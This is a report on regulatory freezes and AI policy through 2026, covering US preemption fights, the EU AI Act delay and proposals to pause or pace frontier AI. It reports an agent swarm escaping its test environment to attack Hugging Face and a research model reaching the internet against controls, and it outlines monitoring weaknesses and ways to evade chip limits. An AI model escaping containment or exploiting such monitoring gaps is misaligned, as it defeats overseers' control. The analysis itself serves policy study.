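The government has since concentrated on making launches easier to license. The LAUNCH Act, a House bill of September 2025, aims to streamline licensing, according to AIP's *Licensing Aerospace Units to New Commercial Heights (LAUNCH) Act of 2025* (2025). In October 2026 the FAA proposed five rules to simplify applications, and on November 9 it published three more proposals. One would let companies switch off a rocket's ability to abort during one phase of flight and switch it back on for a later phase. Jspace News' *FAA proposes three changes to commercial launch safety rules* (2026) reports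 that a fourth document, already in force, corrected errors in several sets of rules, including those for human spaceflight, without changing anyone's obligations. The administration also plans a major overhaul of the licensing rules in 2027 and a hiring drive at the FAA's space office.

None of these measures sets safety standards for passengers. Earlier bills would have extended the freeze to October 2031 or for five years after enactment, but none passed. Congress has until the end of 2027 to decide whether to extend the freeze again. Marcia Smith (2026) reported in *Next Crewed Boeing Starliner Flight Not Until 2028* that Boeing's Starliner, which would join the American spacecraft already flying people, will not carry a crew again until 2028.

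Even if the freeze ends on schedule, passengers will not have safety rules right away. In 2023 the FAA expected to need about five years to produce final rules, including eighteen months for the advisory committee. If the remaining three and a half years of work go as planned and begin in January 2028, the first general safety rules for passengers would appear in the middle of 2031, almost 27 years after Congress passed the original eight-year freeze.

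## Proposals to freeze AI oversight

In May 2024, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank that favors free markets and limited government, proposed a learning period for artificial intelligence. He cited two precedents, the freezes on internet taxes and on spaceflight passenger rules. In *Getting AI Policy Right Through a Learning Period Moratorium*, he argued that Congress should block any new general-purpose AI regulator, new licensing schemes and open-ended liability for algorithms, and override state and local rules that got in the way of a national market.

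Thierer did not specify how long the freeze should last. Existing laws on consumer protection, civil rights and intellectual property would still apply to AI, and states would keep their authority over fields such as education, insurance and policing. During the freeze, every federal agency would review how its current rules covered AI, and experts would work out which problems needed new rules.

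Thierer (2025), in *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, added a political reason for a moratorium. He doubted that Congress could agree on the contents of a federal AI law and saw a moratorium as a way around the disagreement. The internet tax freeze had started from a similar disagreement, and the commission that Congress set up to resolve it failed.

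### The House text of 2025

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a version of Thierer's idea that bound only the states, as part of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a large tax and spending bill. The provision would have barred states, cities and counties for ten years from enforcing any law regulating AI models, AI systems or "automated decision systems" (Frazier and Thierer 2025, *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*). The last category covered any process based on machine learning, statistics or data analysis that produces a score, classification or recommendation and materially influences a human decision. It would probably have included an ordinary credit-scoring formula.

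The provision exempted state laws that made AI easier to deploy, and general laws that treated AI the same way as other systems that do a comparable job. It had no grandfather clause, so states would have had to stop enforcing laws they had already passed. In 1998, by contrast, Congress let states keep the internet access taxes they were already collecting. The House provision also didn't require a study or create a commission to work during the ten-year moratorium.

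Colorado's SB 24-205, passed in 2024, required developers and users of AI to disclose information, file reports and guard against discrimination when they used AI for decisions such as mortgage lending, student admissions and hiring. A bank that judged mortgage applications with an algorithm would have had duties under this law that a bank with human loan officers did not. The freeze would therefore have stopped Colorado from enforcing nearly all of the law, though both banks would still have had to obey general laws against discrimination in lending.

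Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects people's voices from unauthorized imitation, is a harder case. Legislators passed it because AI can clone a singer's voice, but its main rule applies to imitations made by any method, so it would probably have survived the proposed moratorium. The act also makes people liable for distributing software whose main purpose is to produce someone's voice or likeness without permission. An AI company could have argued that this part regulated AI and that no comparable non-AI product existed.

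The House did not define "regulating," so courts would have had to decide which state laws the freeze covered. Frazier and Thierer note that judges often presume Congress did not mean to displace a state's traditional powers unless that intent is clear, a presumption that might have narrowed the freeze.

### Fifty sets of rules, or none

Supporters pointed to the number of state bills. Thierer counted more than 900 AI bills across the country in the first three months of 2025, compared with 743 in all of 2024. But most bills never become law, so the count is a better measure of legislators' interest than of companies' costs. Thierer's evidence about the bills' contents is more persuasive. The bills used terms such as "high-risk," "developer" and "consequential decision" inconsistently, and many defined artificial intelligence differently. A company that sold hiring software nationwide might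 have had to classify the same product differently from state to state.

Supporters also argued that small firms would suffer most. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz said that large technology companies might be able to handle many sets of rules but start-ups could not. Bradley (2025), policy chief of the US Chamber of Commerce, argued that a national learning period would give Congress time to write a single framework. Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, warned of a "complex compliance regime" when he signed his state's law, and supported the freeze a year later. Polis had no obvious commercial interest in the outcome, so his support is better evidence than Andreessen Horowitz's complaint, but none of them put a figure on the cost.

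The burden on small firms also depends on how legislators write each law. California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, applies to companies of any size. A California law on labeling AI-generated images and video applies only to companies with more than a million monthly users. States could have spared small firms by setting size thresholds, though they would not all have chosen the same ones.

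The third argument was competition with China. Representative Brett Guthrie, who chaired the committee that wrote the House provision, warned that overregulation would drive the AI industry abroad. Thierer cited the rapid progress of Chinese companies such as DeepSeek. But those companies gained ground when hardly any American rules specific to AI were in force, so their progress does not show that state laws held American companies back.

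Thierer also credited the light regulation of the 1990s with creating the digital economy, which made up 10 percent of American output in 2022. That policy included a tax freeze, the part most like the House provision, but studies never clearly established that the freeze helped the internet spread.

Opponents objected above all that Congress offered nothing in place of the state laws. More than 140 organizations, including universities and labor unions, signed an open letter warning that AI companies would escape the consequences of the harm they caused, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Both Sides Are Right and Wrong About a Moratorium*. Frazier and Thierer replied that general laws already applied to AI, quoting former FTC head Lina Khan, who had said there was "no AI exemption from the laws on the books."

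Khan was right about the law, but general laws mostly work after someone has noticed a harm and can prove it. A rejected job applicant may never learn that an algorithm made the decision. General laws also do not usually require a developer to publish its safety tests or report a dangerous failure. State legislators were writing AI laws mainly to add duties like these.

Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, argued from the example of social media. She said in the institute's *The GOP Bill That Would Unleash AI Is Getting Closer to Passing* that it is "close to impossible to play catch up" once harmful business models are established. This is the late stage of the Collingridge dilemma, when control has become expensive. The history of online privacy partly supports her, because companies' voluntary programs faded once the threat of federal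 legislation had passed.

### From the House text to the Senate vote

The House provision was part of a budget reconciliation bill, which needs only 51 votes in the Senate instead of the 60 usually needed to end debate. The Byrd rule bars provisions from such bills if they do not affect the budget or affect it only incidentally. A ban on enforcing state laws involves no federal spending, so the House text was likely to fail this test.

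Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, tied the freeze to broadband funding. States that accepted a share of $500 million in new funding would have had to stop enforcing their AI laws for ten years. The provision would have used funding to halt regulation, as a funding pause does to halt research. States could in theory have refused the money, but opponents feared that the wording might also put at risk the roughly $42 billion that Congress had already set aside for the same broadband program.

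The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the Byrd rule, let Cruz's approach go forward, but too few Republicans supported it. Forty state attorneys general from both parties had opposed the House provision, and seventeen Republican governors asked Congress to drop the freeze. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, who had voted for the House bill, said she had not known about the provision and would have voted against the bill if she had.

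At the end of June, Cruz reached a compromise with Marsha Blackburn, a senator from Tennessee who wanted to protect her state's voice law. They cut the freeze to five years and exempted state laws on children's online safety and on the use of a person's name, voice or likeness. But the exemption covered only laws that did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems, so companies could have challenged the laws Blackburn wanted to protect. She withdrew her support a day later and proposed removing the freeze altogether.

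On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposed freeze on state AI laws, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina opposed. The margin exaggerates the opposition to the freeze, because supporters, including Cruz, also voted to remove it once the compromise had collapsed. Still, the governors' resistance mattered. Few states had much money at stake in the internet tax freeze, whereas the AI freeze would have taken a whole field of lawmaking away from every state.

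Republican leaders tried again that autumn. Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported in November that they were circulating new language. They considered adding it to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes and had used a year earlier to extend the spaceflight freeze. They dropped the idea in early December after members of both parties objected.

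### The executive order in court

President Trump then acted without Congress. He signed an executive order on December 11, 2025, and the text appears in the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A president cannot cancel a state law by order, so Trump told federal agencies to put pressure on the states in other ways:

- The Justice Department would set up a task force whose only job was to challenge state AI laws in court.
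- The Commerce Department would publish a list of "onerous" state laws within 90 days.
- States on that list would lose access to some of their remaining broadband money, as far as federal law allowed.
- Other agencies would consider giving certain grants only to states that had no such laws or agreed not to enforce them.
- The Federal Communications Commission and the FTC would look for ways to override state laws through federal rules they already had the power to make or interpret.

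The order has no end date, but Trump presented it as a stopgap until Congress passed a "minimally burdensome national standard." The bill he asked his advisers to draft would leave in place state laws on child safety, data centers and the states' own use of AI.

Colorado's SB 24-205 was the only state law named in Trump's order, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). On April 9, 2026, Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued to block the law before it took effect at the end of June. *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law*, a summary by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, links the government's decision to join the suit to the order.

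The Justice Department (2026) argued that Colorado's law violated the Constitution's equal protection guarantee by requiring companies to prevent unintended differences in how their products affected people of different races or sexes, and by exempting discrimination meant to increase diversity. Neither argument concerned the cost of complying with fifty different state laws. Winning on these grounds would have helped challenge laws like Colorado's, but not a state law on, for example, safety tests for the most capable models.

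Colorado then replaced SB 24-205 with a milder law, SB 189. The lawsuit may have sped up the change, but Polis had criticized the original law from the start. In July 2026 the administration was still using the repealed law as its main example in a proposal aimed at state AI rules, according to *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026).

Minnesota kept its law banning "nudification" tools, which turn ordinary pictures of people into realistic nude images. The law sets penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued on July 27, five days before the ban took effect, claiming that it restricted free speech. The Justice Department filed in support of xAI (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*).

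On September 4, the judge refused to suspend the law. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, the main reasons were that xAI had waited about three months after the law passed before suing and had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm. The decision therefore did not settle whether the ban is constitutional, and xAI appealed.

The order may have made some legislators more cautious, but it did not stop states from passing AI laws. Several months after Trump signed the order, Illinois passed a law on the safety of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. A group of House Democrats proposed repealing the order, according to *Beyer, Matsui, Lieu, Jacobs, McClain Delaney Introduce Legislation*, from the Office of Congressman Don Beyer.

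### Audits in exchange for preemption

In March 2026 the White House published the legislative framework that Trump had asked for. It urged Congress to override burdensome state AI laws and advised against creating a new federal body to write AI rules. A law based on this framework would have done little more than the 2025 freeze to replace the state laws it overrode.

Congress can also preempt state laws by replacing them with a federal standard, as it has for medical devices and airline routes and fares. An AI developer would then have one set of duties rather than several. The House text of 2025 would instead have left developers with no duties specific to AI unless Congress added some later.

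In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill of the second kind, the Great American AI Act. Obernolte had supported the 2025 freeze, while Trahan had wanted more oversight of AI. She said she was persuaded to work on the bill by Anthropic's Mythos model, whose hacking abilities had alarmed officials that April.

According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), the draft would require large developers of frontier models to publish plans for dealing with catastrophic risks, follow them and report safety incidents. They would also have to hire licensed private auditors to judge whether the plans were good enough. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department, would license the auditors. Its authorized budget would rise from $15 million to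 $100 million a year. State attorneys general could help enforce the federal rules. In return, states would lose the power to regulate the development of AI models for three years.

| Proposal | What states would lose | What would replace it | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| House text, May 2025 | Enforcement of AI-specific laws | Nothing new | 10 years |
| Senate compromise, June 2025 | The same, in states that took new broadband money, with some exemptions | Nothing new | 5 years |
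| Executive order, December 2025 | Some federal money, plus any laws defeated in court | Nothing yet | Until Congress acts |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Laws specifically regulating model development | Federal reporting rules and audits | 3 years |

In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026), a legal researcher who works on AI risks, called the draft the best federal plan for frontier AI so far but concluded that Congress should not pass it as written. Bullock saw the auditing rules as its main benefit. Illinois already required audits, but its law gave no agency clear authority to set detailed standards for them. Because companies choose and pay their auditors, auditors could compete by being easy to satisfy. The draft would let CAISI license auditors, set minimum standards and regulate conflicts of interest. However, it did not clearly require companies to fix the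 problems auditors found.

The draft would override state laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models, and the dispute over preemption centered on those two words. The draft defined development to include training a model and testing it before release. Trahan's office expected this to affect only a few laws. The frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would become national standards, while AB 2013 and part of California's labeling law would lapse. States could still regulate how people use AI products after release.

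Bullock expected courts to go further and look at what a law does in practice, as the Supreme Court did in a 2012 case about meat. Federal law barred states from regulating slaughterhouses, so California banned the sale of meat from pigs that slaughterhouses had treated inhumanely. The Court struck down the ban because it in effect regulated the slaughterhouses. By the same reasoning, a state law requiring a company's chatbot to protect children could count as regulating development if the company could comply only by retraining the model. Bullock thought several such laws might be struck down, and that parts of a Texas law against developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material almost certainly would be.

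The states would regain their powers after three years unless Congress acted, while the federal rules would remain. Trahan's office said this would force Congress to stay engaged. However, Congress has repeatedly extended the freezes on internet taxes and spaceflight rules, so an end date gives the states only modest protection. Bullock was more worried about the laws that states would fail to pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029 as AI became more capable. The existing state laws were meant as a foundation for stricter ones. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* included a similar criticism, that the state laws set a floor others could build on and the draft would replace it with a ceiling. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers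 of advanced AI.

On June 12, days after the draft appeared, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it for everyone. Bullock argued that officials had improvised with powers meant for other purposes and had given the company no due process. This is a strong argument for a federal law, but it does not show that the law must override the states.

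### The position in December 2026

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. It still set a single national standard for transparency, auditing and reporting (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*). Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would let the government block unsafe models and would also override state AI laws.

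Two days after that report, a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) wrote to the Senate's leaders. They cited a series of AI incidents that summer and asked for binding federal safety standards that states could exceed. They wrote that Congress "should not eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards." Americans for Responsible Innovation had separately criticized the July bill for overriding state safeguards and for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations.

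By early December the leading bills had dropped preemption of this kind. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared Trahan's newly revised FRONTIER Act with Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, a draft from two House Democrats and a Republican. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, provide for testing of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues called the change "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable."

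The shift had drawbacks. Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the new FRONTIER Act, though Trahan says they are still talking. Of the three bills, only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican backer. A federal floor also does not resolve the complaint that began the debate, since a company would have to meet the federal rules and any stricter ones in each state where it operates. A company can often do this by following the strictest rules everywhere, but if state rules conflict, as Thierer feared, a floor does not remove the conflict.

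None of the three bills is law. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, which makes a freeze with no federal replacement less likely, but Trump can still veto any bill. Until Congress acts, state laws remain in force unless a court suspends them, and the executive order stays in effect.

### The European Union's postponement

The European Union decided to delay rules it had already written. The AI Act of 2024 sets duties for "high-risk" AI systems, including those that sort job applicants, assess people's credit or score exams. Providers must manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep technical records and make sure people can oversee the system. These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, or a year later for AI used as a safety component in products such as medical devices and machinery.

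In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a postponement as part of a package to simplify EU digital law. It explained that European standards bodies were late with the technical standards that tell companies how to comply, and that several countries had not yet appointed the authorities that would enforce the rules. Without the standards, a small company would have had to interpret duties such as "appropriate" human oversight itself or pay consultants to do it. Industry had also asked for more time.

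The Commission wanted the duties to start some months after it confirmed that the standards and other support were ready, with a final deadline in case they never were. The European Parliament and the member states preferred fixed dates, so that companies would know when to comply, and the text they adopted in 2026 includes them.

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone uses such as hiring and credit | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
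| AI in regulated products such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

The delay is shorter than any of the American proposals, and it leaves the rest of the act in place, including its bans on a few uses of AI and its duties for developers of general-purpose models. It also ends on fixed dates. If the Commission had been able to wait for the standards, slow work by the standards bodies, where industry experts do much of the drafting, could have held up the delayed duties until the final deadline.

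Civil society groups such as European Digital Rights objected that the EU was weakening protections before anyone had tried them, and that companies that had prepared on time would lose their advantage over those that had not. The EU's data protection authorities warned about the effect on fundamental rights. Critics also feared that a first delay would make a second easier to obtain.

The postponement also exempts more systems under the original act's grandfather clause. High-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly, though public authorities must make theirs comply by 2030. A company selling hiring software in early 2027, which would have had to comply under the old date, can now keep selling the same version after December 2027 without meeting the duties. Some effects of the sixteen-month delay will therefore continue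 for as long as such products remain on the market.

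## Proposals to freeze or slow AI capabilities

On March 22, 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published the first call to pause AI development that drew worldwide attention. The signers of this open letter asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

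The signers wanted laboratories to use the pause to agree on shared safety protocols that outside experts would audit. If the companies did not stop quickly, the signers wanted governments to impose a moratorium. No major company announced a pause, and no government imposed one. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that April that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, so a pause might have had little effect on OpenAI at first. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, in July. In October President Biden ordered developers to report very large training runs to the government, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

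In October 2025 the same institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks. Its signers included Bengio, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the political strategist Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. They wanted the prohibition to last until there was broad scientific consensus that superintelligence could be built safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it. Scientists had attached similar conditions to embryo editing in 2015, and in both cases nobody was responsible for deciding when the conditions were met.

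That December, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont called for a moratorium on building new AI data centers so that democratic institutions could catch up with the technology. This would have limited the supply of computing power but left companies free to train any model in their existing data centers.

### The proposals of 2026

By mid-2026 AI was doing a growing share of building new AI, and some AI companies began to ask for a way to slow down. On June 4 Anthropic published *When AI Builds Itself*, written, according to Quartz (2026), by co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who leads the company's research arm. They were concerned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors with no person directing each step. EM360Tech reported that the company did not claim this had happened or was inevitable, but thought it could happen before most institutions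 were ready.

Clark and Favaro wanted the world to be able to slow or temporarily pause the development of frontier models. They said this would require several well-resourced laboratories, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions. The laboratories would have to agree in advance on what would start and end the pause, and someone would have to check that all of them had stopped. Clark and Favaro did not propose specific conditions, and Anthropic planned to discuss such questions with policymakers, researchers and other companies, according to Arab News' *Anthropic says AI labs need coordinated plan to halt development* (2026).

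On July 28 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and other leading companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier." It had 1,273 verified signatures two days later, according to Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026). The statement asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development," as quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). The signers wanted the means to exist in case a slowdown became necessary, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026), but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

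*How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, defined pacing as controlling when AIs above a specified capability level are developed within a given jurisdiction, which could be one country or the whole world. The group had already published a plan for doing this by international agreement, but it now thought it might be better to start with domestic regulation.

On September 12, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further and argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies had to improve their models' capabilities more slowly. Less than a month earlier, Anthropic had said that it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because AI was helping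 to build the next generation of AI. Second, during testing, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had escaped their confined environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share code. Nobody was hurt, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

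Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company would give a team of outside evaluators lasting access to its work, much like an employee's, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need government help, because some forms of coordination are legally difficult.
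3. The United States and other democracies would try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as anyone could verify compliance.

Amodei proposed that companies take enough time to make each model safe and that outside evaluators confirm they had, but he did not ask companies to stop training models. Altman and Musk publicly agreed within a day, and Altman promised similar outside oversight at OpenAI, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree*. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had earlier been open to a pause as long as it applied to everyone, as *What's Happening Now* noted in June. None of the three specified when development should slow or by how much.

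On November 30, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Amodei suggested a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic began with 14. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported that the 14 days could increase over time. Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

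| Proposal | What it would stop | How long | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Training of models more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | Shared, audited safety protocols |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | No date | Scientific consensus on safety and strong public support |
| Sanders, December 2025 | Construction of AI data centers | No date | Nothing precise |
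| Anthropic, June 2026 | Frontier development in several countries | Temporary | Conditions that the parties would agree on in advance |
| "Pacing the Frontier," July 2026 | Nothing yet | – | – |
| Amodei, September 2026 | Nothing outright; slower growth in capabilities | No date | Outside confirmation that each model is safe enough |
| Amodei, November 2026 | Use of a new model to improve its successors | 60 to 90 days per model by law, 14 at Anthropic | The end of the waiting period |

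The later proposals are less demanding than the earlier ones but easier to carry out, because a company can tell when 14 days have passed but has no clear way to tell when the public strongly supports superintelligence.

### Halts that happened

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department imposed export controls that kept Anthropic's two most advanced models off the market until July 1. The government also asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6. An October article on the legal site Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, described the result as licensing in practice.

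This halt took effect quickly, and Anthropic had not volunteered for it. Customers could not use the models, but Anthropic could still train new ones. In a June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had supported giving the government power to block unsafe models, modeled on aviation safety. But he wanted outside testing first and protection against arbitrary decisions.

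OpenAI imposed the next halt on itself, announcing it on August 18 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Its two main reasons were the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability, a danger threshold in OpenAI's safety rules.

OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it planned to release. In reinforcement learning, a model practices tasks and receives rewards for good results. Right after the attack, OpenAI had also stopped running frontier models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. Staff then reviewed the research jobs one by one to decide which could safely resume. On August 18, many of Astra's jobs were still on hold, as was the largest reinforcement learning run OpenAI had planned,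 which would wait until smaller runs had provided more evidence that the model behaved as intended.

During the pause, engineers isolated the systems that run model-written code and disconnected more of them from the internet. OpenAI also extended its monitoring. Detectors now check a model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and written reasoning. The system is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes. If they cannot rule out a real problem in another 30 minutes, they are expected to stop the job. The monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors.

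This system has weaknesses. A fast attack could do a lot of damage in an hour. The investigators also rely partly on the model's written reasoning, and Fortune (2026) noted research showing that such reasoning does not always reflect a model's real motives. OpenAI said it trained its models in a way meant to minimize this problem.

The pause delayed OpenAI's products only briefly. The company released GPT-6 Astra about two weeks after the announcement, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, still believed that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer."

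OpenAI paused again within weeks, after a research model gained limited access to the internet on September 20, which the August changes were supposed to prevent. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until October 1. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, it reported that it now trained frontier models with no live internet connection and had its strongest models constantly test the barriers. Staff could also use a central system to stop a job's output within 35 seconds of giving the order, but someone still had to notice the problem first. OpenAI began to require one review before a model moved from research to staff use and another before release.

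All three halts lasted less than three weeks. OpenAI's pauses are the better evidence that a short halt can produce something useful, because the company had specific faults to fix and engineers to fix them. They are weak evidence that companies would accept a long halt, because OpenAI decided when to stop and when to start again, and kept selling its existing models throughout. In August it said only that it intended to involve outside organizations.

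### Defining a limit and checking it

A company can pause for two weeks on its own terms, but a halt among rivals needs a limit that outsiders can measure. Most proposals limit computing power because developers can calculate it before training begins. People fear what models can do, but developers can measure a model's abilities only after training it, and a capable model may hide them.

Proposed limits are usually set by the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run. Some laws already use this measure to decide which companies have extra duties. The EU's AI Act treats a general-purpose model as a possible source of systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, and California's frontier safety law applies above 10²⁶. Neither law stops anyone from training a larger model.

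In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, drafted a treaty that would. The United States and China would lead a coalition of countries that accepted these limits:

| Operations in a training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² | Allowed |
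| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Allowed, but declared in advance and monitored |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited |

The treaty would also prohibit using more than 10²³ operations to train an existing model further. By common estimates, OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023. That is twenty times the treaty's limit for a new model. The drafters set the limit low partly because developers keep finding ways to train more capable models with the same amount of computing.

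Inspectors would enforce the limits by tracking AI chips. Only a few companies make the most advanced chips, so governments could follow the chips from the factory to the data center. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to be in a registered facility, where inspectors could check how it was being used.

An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at a precision often used for training, so 16 of them running at full speed would take about two years to reach 10²⁴ operations. A data center with 100,000 of these chips would need less than three hours. Real training runs are slower, so someone who hid a cluster just under the limit would need years to train a prohibited model. But a group that secretly linked ten such clusters could do it in about ten weeks at full speed.

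Better training methods would weaken the limit even if nobody cheated. If training became three times as efficient every year, 10²⁴ operations would do as much after two years as 9 × 10²⁴ did at the start. The drafters would therefore ban research aimed at superintelligence and research that would make the treaty harder to verify. The research ban is the hardest part to enforce because a small team can work out a better training method on ordinary computers, while a data center uses a lot of electricity and is hard to conceal. The drafters propose legal bans and several kinds of checks, and they concede that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

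Amodei's embedded evaluators would work inside the company, as bank supervisors do, and could see how staff trained a model and what they used it for. The 14-day rule needs this kind of check, because a count of chips cannot show whether a model is helping to design its successor or answering customers. But this works only if the company lets evaluators in and shows them its real work. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, described their access as permanent. Chip tracking could help find undeclared projects, while evaluators examine the declared ones.

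### Objections and replies

Clark and Favaro themselves raised one of the main objections to a pause by a single laboratory. They wrote that it could begin immediately but would only "change who the front-runner is." Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the companies as being in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would be better off if all slowed down, but any company that did so alone would be worse off.

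This is truer of long halts than of short ones, since OpenAI stopped some of its work twice and remained a leader. Amodei also argues that a company can get its rivals to follow its example, because they compete for the same employees. Altman's quick promise of outside oversight fits this theory. But letting in evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than falling behind, and no rival had matched Anthropic's 14 days by early December. Parekh reported that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the announcement, which suggests that investors expected the wait to cost the company little, though one morning's price is weak evidence.

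Critics on the other side thought 14 days was almost nothing. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compared the AI race to driving at 90 kilometers an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and the offer to slowing to 85 when the only safe course was to stop. If Anthropic builds six more generations of its Claude models once self-improvement takes off, as Häggström supposes, the 14-day waits add up to 84 days. The waits that Amodei would put into law add up to between 12 and 18 months, close to the extra "year or two" that he thinks would greatly reduce the danger. The actual delay could be shorter than these totals, because during each wait Anthropic may still use older models for research and the new one for anything except improving future models.

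Many people's decisive objection is that Chinese companies could catch up with and overtake American ones that slowed down. Amodei gives this as a reason to oppose a full pause, writing that democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. For a slowdown without China, Amodei proposes going only as far as the American lead allows and protecting that lead by restricting exports of advanced chips. Supporters of a treaty answer that China would be a party to it and would also be in danger from AI that nobody could control. The Council on Foreign Relations called Anthropic's June plan an extremely complex form of arms control.

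Secret work makes any agreement harder to enforce. The technology analyst Rob Enderle told SiliconANGLE (2026) that tracking scattered computing resources, private data centers and research around the world would be much harder than monitoring nuclear facilities. According to the article, developers can also hide training runs more easily than missile silos. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* also noted that a slowdown would be hard to monitor or enforce. Secrecy is less of a problem for the largest runs, which need vast amounts of power and chips from a few manufacturers, than for small clusters and new methods. An agreement could tolerate a little cheating if cheaters stayed far behind the frontier, but not if a small secret project could catch up by using AI to improve AI.

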